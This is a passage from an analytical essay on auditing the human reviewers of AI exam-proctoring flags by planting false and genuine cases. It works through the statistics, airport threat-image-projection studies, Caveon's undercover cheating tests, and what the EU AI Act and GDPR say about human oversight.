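Planting flags at a rate that looks low can still change the reviewers' work considerably. In the earlier example with 10,000 sessions and 1% copy-typers, the detector raises 179 flags, of which 55% are false. If the company planted flags on 1% of sessions, it would add 100 more. Over a third of the flags would then be planted, and 71% of all flags would be false. Reviewers who noticed would have good reason to become more sceptical, and they would probably reject more correct flags too.

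The company should therefore set the rate as a share of flags. If planted flags make up 5% of all flags, reviewers see about nine of them for every 10,000 sessions. A large test company could collect a hundred decisions on planted flags fairly quickly, but a university that monitors a few thousand exams a year would need decades. Small institutions would have to pool their results or accept a higher rate.

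### How many decisions are enough

If reviewers make n independent decisions and uphold a share p of the planted flags, the margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The 1.96 makes this a 95% margin, so about 95 of 100 such tests would come within that distance of the true share. With 170 decisions and a share near 50%, the margin is about 7.5 percentage points. For one reviewer with 20 decisions and a share near 29%, it is about 20 points, so her true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 49%.

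Twenty decisions are too few to judge a reviewer by. Suppose a company has 50 equally good reviewers, each of whom would uphold 29% of planted flags in the long run. After 20 flags each, about two of the 50 will have upheld at least half of theirs by chance alone. If the company disciplined everyone who upheld half or more, it would punish those two even though they are as good as the rest.

Detecting a change in the whole group takes fewer decisions per person. The number needed in each period is

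n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares upheld before and after the change, and m is their average. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a fall from 50% to 29%, the company needs about 84 decisions in each period. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 39% versus 29%, takes about 350 decisions in each group, so a company that wants to detect a ten-point gap between any two of three nationalities needs more than 1,000 in total.

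All of these figures assume that the decisions are independent, but decisions by the same reviewer tend to resemble each other, which widens the margins. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

In this formula, k is the number of decisions per reviewer, and ρ measures how similar one reviewer's decisions are to each other. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than decisions by different reviewers, and 1 if each reviewer always decides the same way. The company multiplies either the number of decisions it needs by the design effect or the margin of error by the square root of the design effect.

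If 17 reviewers make ten decisions each and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The margin for 170 decisions then grows from 7.5 points to 10.4, and detecting the fall from 50% to 29% takes about 160 decisions per period instead of 84. If only ten reviewers make 17 decisions each, the margin grows to 12.1 points, so it is better to spread planted flags over many reviewers. If the same people take part before and after a change, the company can also recover some of the lost precision by comparing each reviewer's results from the two periods.

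### Threat image projection at airports

Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The airport screener presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the added image. Airports usually do this with 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, and EU rules require additional training for screeners who detect too few of the images.

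Buser and colleagues studied nearly 1.2 million of these projections, which 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. They wanted to know how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, is needed for decisions with consequences for an individual.

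The researchers split each screener's results into two random halves and checked how closely the halves agreed. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average detection rate stayed below 90%. Averaged over the four years, a reliability of 0.8 needed 214 images and 0.9 needed 481. The number of images needed rose over time because most screeners came to score near the maximum, so the results no longer separated them well.

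A proctor who reviews 400 flags a year, 5% of them planted, would see 20 planted flags a year and take five years to reach 100. But proctors may differ more from each other than these screeners did, and larger differences take fewer decisions to detect. With a ρ of 0.1, 21 planted flags would give a reliability of 0.7, and 36 would give 0.8. No published figure for ρ among exam proctors is available, so a company should estimate it from its own data before using the results against anyone.

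Scores on projected images also predicted how well screeners found real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people carried prohibited items in their baggage, and screeners found the item 79% of the time. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding it, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. But screeners detected projected images more often than real items. A company that plants flags should expect a similar gap and use its results mainly to compare reviewers, groups or months, not to estimate how many real false alarms its reviewers uphold.

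### How the test can change the reviewers

Airports project images of weapons partly because people often miss things they rarely see. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for a target that was either rare or present about half the time. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one (a higher c), but their ability to recognise a target (d′) did not reliably change. The shift in c was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the published average may be too high.

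If this applies to proctors, planted false alarms will make them less willing to uphold flags, and planted cheating will make them more willing. Immediate feedback would probably strengthen both effects. A monthly summary might strengthen them less, but Caruso and colleagues found evidence on delayed feedback in only one publication.

Planted cases can also direct people's attention too narrowly. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among L shapes when only 10% of the screens contained one. They found more of the Ts when the researchers added 50 screens that all had a T and gave feedback on them, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared on the added screens. A company that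 plants only hidden phones may make its reviewers better at noticing phones but not notes.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that professionals also have difficulty with rare targets, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that these screeners improved during a run of bags with many banned objects and kept some of the improvement when the objects became rare again. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that such runs increased false alarms in an earlier laboratory study, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases improved sensitivity no more than having two people screen each image. Planted flags are therefore useful mainly for what a company can measure with them, and any improvement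 in the reviewers would be an added benefit.

### Why a company also needs planted cheating

A reviewer who rejects every flag gets a perfect score on planted false alarms. Airports have the opposite problem. The usual form of threat image projection measures only whether screeners find the planted weapons, so a screener who stopped every bag would score perfectly. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate false alarms because the system recorded only how many bags without planted weapons were stopped, and screeners stopped many of those for good reasons, such as oversized liquids. Some systems replace real bags with complete stored images, which can include harmless bags.

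For exams, the company could ask volunteers to copy their answers. It could then send its reviewers the volunteers' sessions that the detector flags, alongside the planted false alarms. This would let it calculate discernment without assuming that genuine flags are correct. Suppose that new guidelines raise the share of false alarms that reviewers reject from 71% to 90%, but the share of correct flags they uphold falls from 87% to 60%. Then d′ would fall from 1.68 to about 1.53, which the company would miss if it measured only how often reviewers reject false alarms. The company could also use the volunteers' sessions that the detector misses to check whether reviewers notice unflagged cheating.

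In an undated blog post, Duolingo says it hired former spies to cheat on its English test using fake IDs, deepfakes, outside help and other methods. It mixed their sessions with real ones and did not tell its security team which they were. Duolingo claims the test withstood every attack, but it also says the team found areas to improve. It doesn't give the number of attempts or separate results for outside help, the method closest to copy-typing.

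### Caveon's undercover test of proctors

Caveon, an American exam security company, sends undercover test takers called Secret Shoppers to its clients' exams. They register like ordinary candidates, break the rules on purpose and record how the proctor reacts. Caveon's press release *Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (2026) covers more than 100 administrations of American certification and licensing exams. It reports that proctors missed over 90% of the scripted attempts to cheat or steal questions.

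| Where | What happened | Share of undercover test takers |
|---|---|---|
| Test centre | Carried notes or other banned materials through check-in | 97% |
| Test centre | Took at least one phone into the exam room | 52% |
| Test centre | Used a concealed phone to photograph questions | 85% of those who had one in the room |
| Online | Kept printed notes within reach and used them unnoticed | 91% |
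| Online | Took photographs with a phone undetected | 96% of those who used one |
| Online | Finished the exam with another person in the room | 60% |

Caveon has a commercial interest in these results. The same press release promotes Observer, Caveon's own monitoring system, as an answer to the weaknesses of proctoring. It gives percentages without counts, and the clients who asked for a test may not be typical of exam providers.

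Caveon's other descriptions of the results don't entirely match. In *Caveon Secret Shopping Data Release*, its marketing director, Aleia Kim, says the company had already presented them at a conference in 2024, although the press release calls the study recently completed. She also says the exams took place in several countries. On another page, Caveon describes the 90% as people who went undetected "or were merely warned", which is a weaker claim. Foster Green's *When the Secret Shopper Sits for the Exam* gives an example of remote testing in which the proctor noticed two of nine violations, so 78% went undetected.

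The undercover test takers also judged whether the proctor had noticed themselves, so a proctor who saw a phone, said nothing and reported it afterwards could have counted as a miss. But a few such cases wouldn't explain figures this high, and proctors would still be missing most of the cheating if the true share were 70%.

Because every undercover test taker cheated, Caveon's results can't show how often the proctors accuse honest people. These proctors also supervised exams live, and when they did notice something, they usually gave a warning and let the exam continue. Kim attributes this to the paperwork, refunds and heated disputes that follow when a proctor ends an exam. Live proctors may therefore have more reason to overlook cheating than to accuse someone wrongly. By contrast, Observer's software triggers human review when risk indicators pass a threshold. Planted false alarms would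 be a natural way to test that system, but Caveon reports none.

### Objections to planted flags

One objection is that a company shouldn't deceive its own staff. The deception is limited if reviewers know that some flags are planted, as the airport screeners knew about the projected images. Knowing this may make reviewers more careful, which is an advantage in a permanent test because honest test takers benefit for as long as the extra care lasts.

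How the company uses the results matters more than the deception itself. Buser and colleagues mention that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. If an exam company did this on the basis of 20 planted flags, it would treat some reviewers unfairly, and others would learn to reject flags to protect themselves. It would be fairer to use individual results for coaching and penalise only clear misconduct, such as upholding flags without opening the recording.

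The company should also consider the test takers, who submitted their recordings to get a score, not to help test its staff. When the company plants a flag, a stranger watches them under a false accusation of cheating. The company should at least disclose this use when people register. Using volunteers would avoid the problem.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% contained visible errors or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. If screeners look for such errors instead of weapons, their scores will rise but security will get worse.

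An exam proctor could similarly spot a planted flag because it points to an odd moment or because the session is several weeks old. To check for this, the company could occasionally show reviewers a set of old flags, half of them planted, and ask which ones were planted. If reviewers are right much more than half the time, the company needs more convincing fakes. Recognisable fakes could also harm the review of genuine flags, because a reviewer who mistakes a genuine flag for a planted one may reject it without looking.

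Some of the supposedly honest sessions will contain unnoticed cheating. This hardly matters while reviewers make many mistakes. If 2% of the chosen test takers had cheated and reviewers upheld the flag on all of them, a measured rate of 29% would mean that reviewers upheld about 27.6% of the flags on honest people. But if reviewers improved until they upheld only 3% of planted flags, about two-thirds of their apparent mistakes would be correct decisions. Sessions from supervised volunteers therefore become more important to the company as reviewers improve.

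### What the law and professional standards require

The EU's AI Act places special duties on high-risk uses of AI. Annex III lists these uses, which include systems that monitor students and detect prohibited behaviour during tests in the context of educational and vocational institutions. This clearly covers proctoring software that a university uses for its own exams. It is less clear whether it covers proctoring software for an English test that a private company sells to university applicants.

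The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, including exam monitoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (which the article names), interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article limits the share of false flags that reviewers may uphold.

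A company could formally satisfy part of Article 14 by warning its reviewers about automation bias, even if they still upheld half of all false flags. Planted flags would show whether the warning had any effect. They would also suit the Act's documentation rules. In *AI Cards*, which uses an exam proctoring system as its example, Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues (2024) analysed these rules before the final text appeared. They point out that providers have to document a system's risks in advance, although some risks may not become visible until people use it, and they see a need for feedback afterwards. Regular results from planted flags would provide some of that feedback, but a regulator would still have to decide whether upholding 29% of planted flags counts as effective oversight.

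With some exceptions, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a score needed for a university place could well count as such an effect. A company with human reviewers can argue that its decisions are not solely automated.

The EU's Court of Justice limited a similar defence in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency had calculated a credit score, and a lender had refused a loan. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The closest equivalent in exams is a software company whose flags a university upholds almost automatically. It is unclear how the ruling would apply to a company whose own proctors review its flags.

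Planted flags could also provide evidence of whether people are making the decisions. If reviewers upheld planted flags as often as correct ones, the company could hardly claim that they were. A large difference would show that reviewers exercise some judgement, but not that they did so in a particular test taker's case. To prove that, the company would need the reasons the reviewer recorded at the time.

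Professional standards are less specific. The main American reference, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), addresses AI only in connection with automated essay scoring, according to Burstein. The standards she wrote for Duolingo call for proctoring procedures that identify cheating fairly and reliably, training in the use of AI, a way for proctors to report suspected AI bias, and documents that acknowledge automation bias. They don't explicitly require Duolingo to measure how often its proctors uphold false flags, and a disclaimer states that they are not legally binding.

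An industry standard could require companies to publish the share of planted false alarms and the share of planted cheating that their reviewers upheld, along with the number of decisions and reviewers behind each figure. Universities could then consider the quality of review when choosing which exams to accept.
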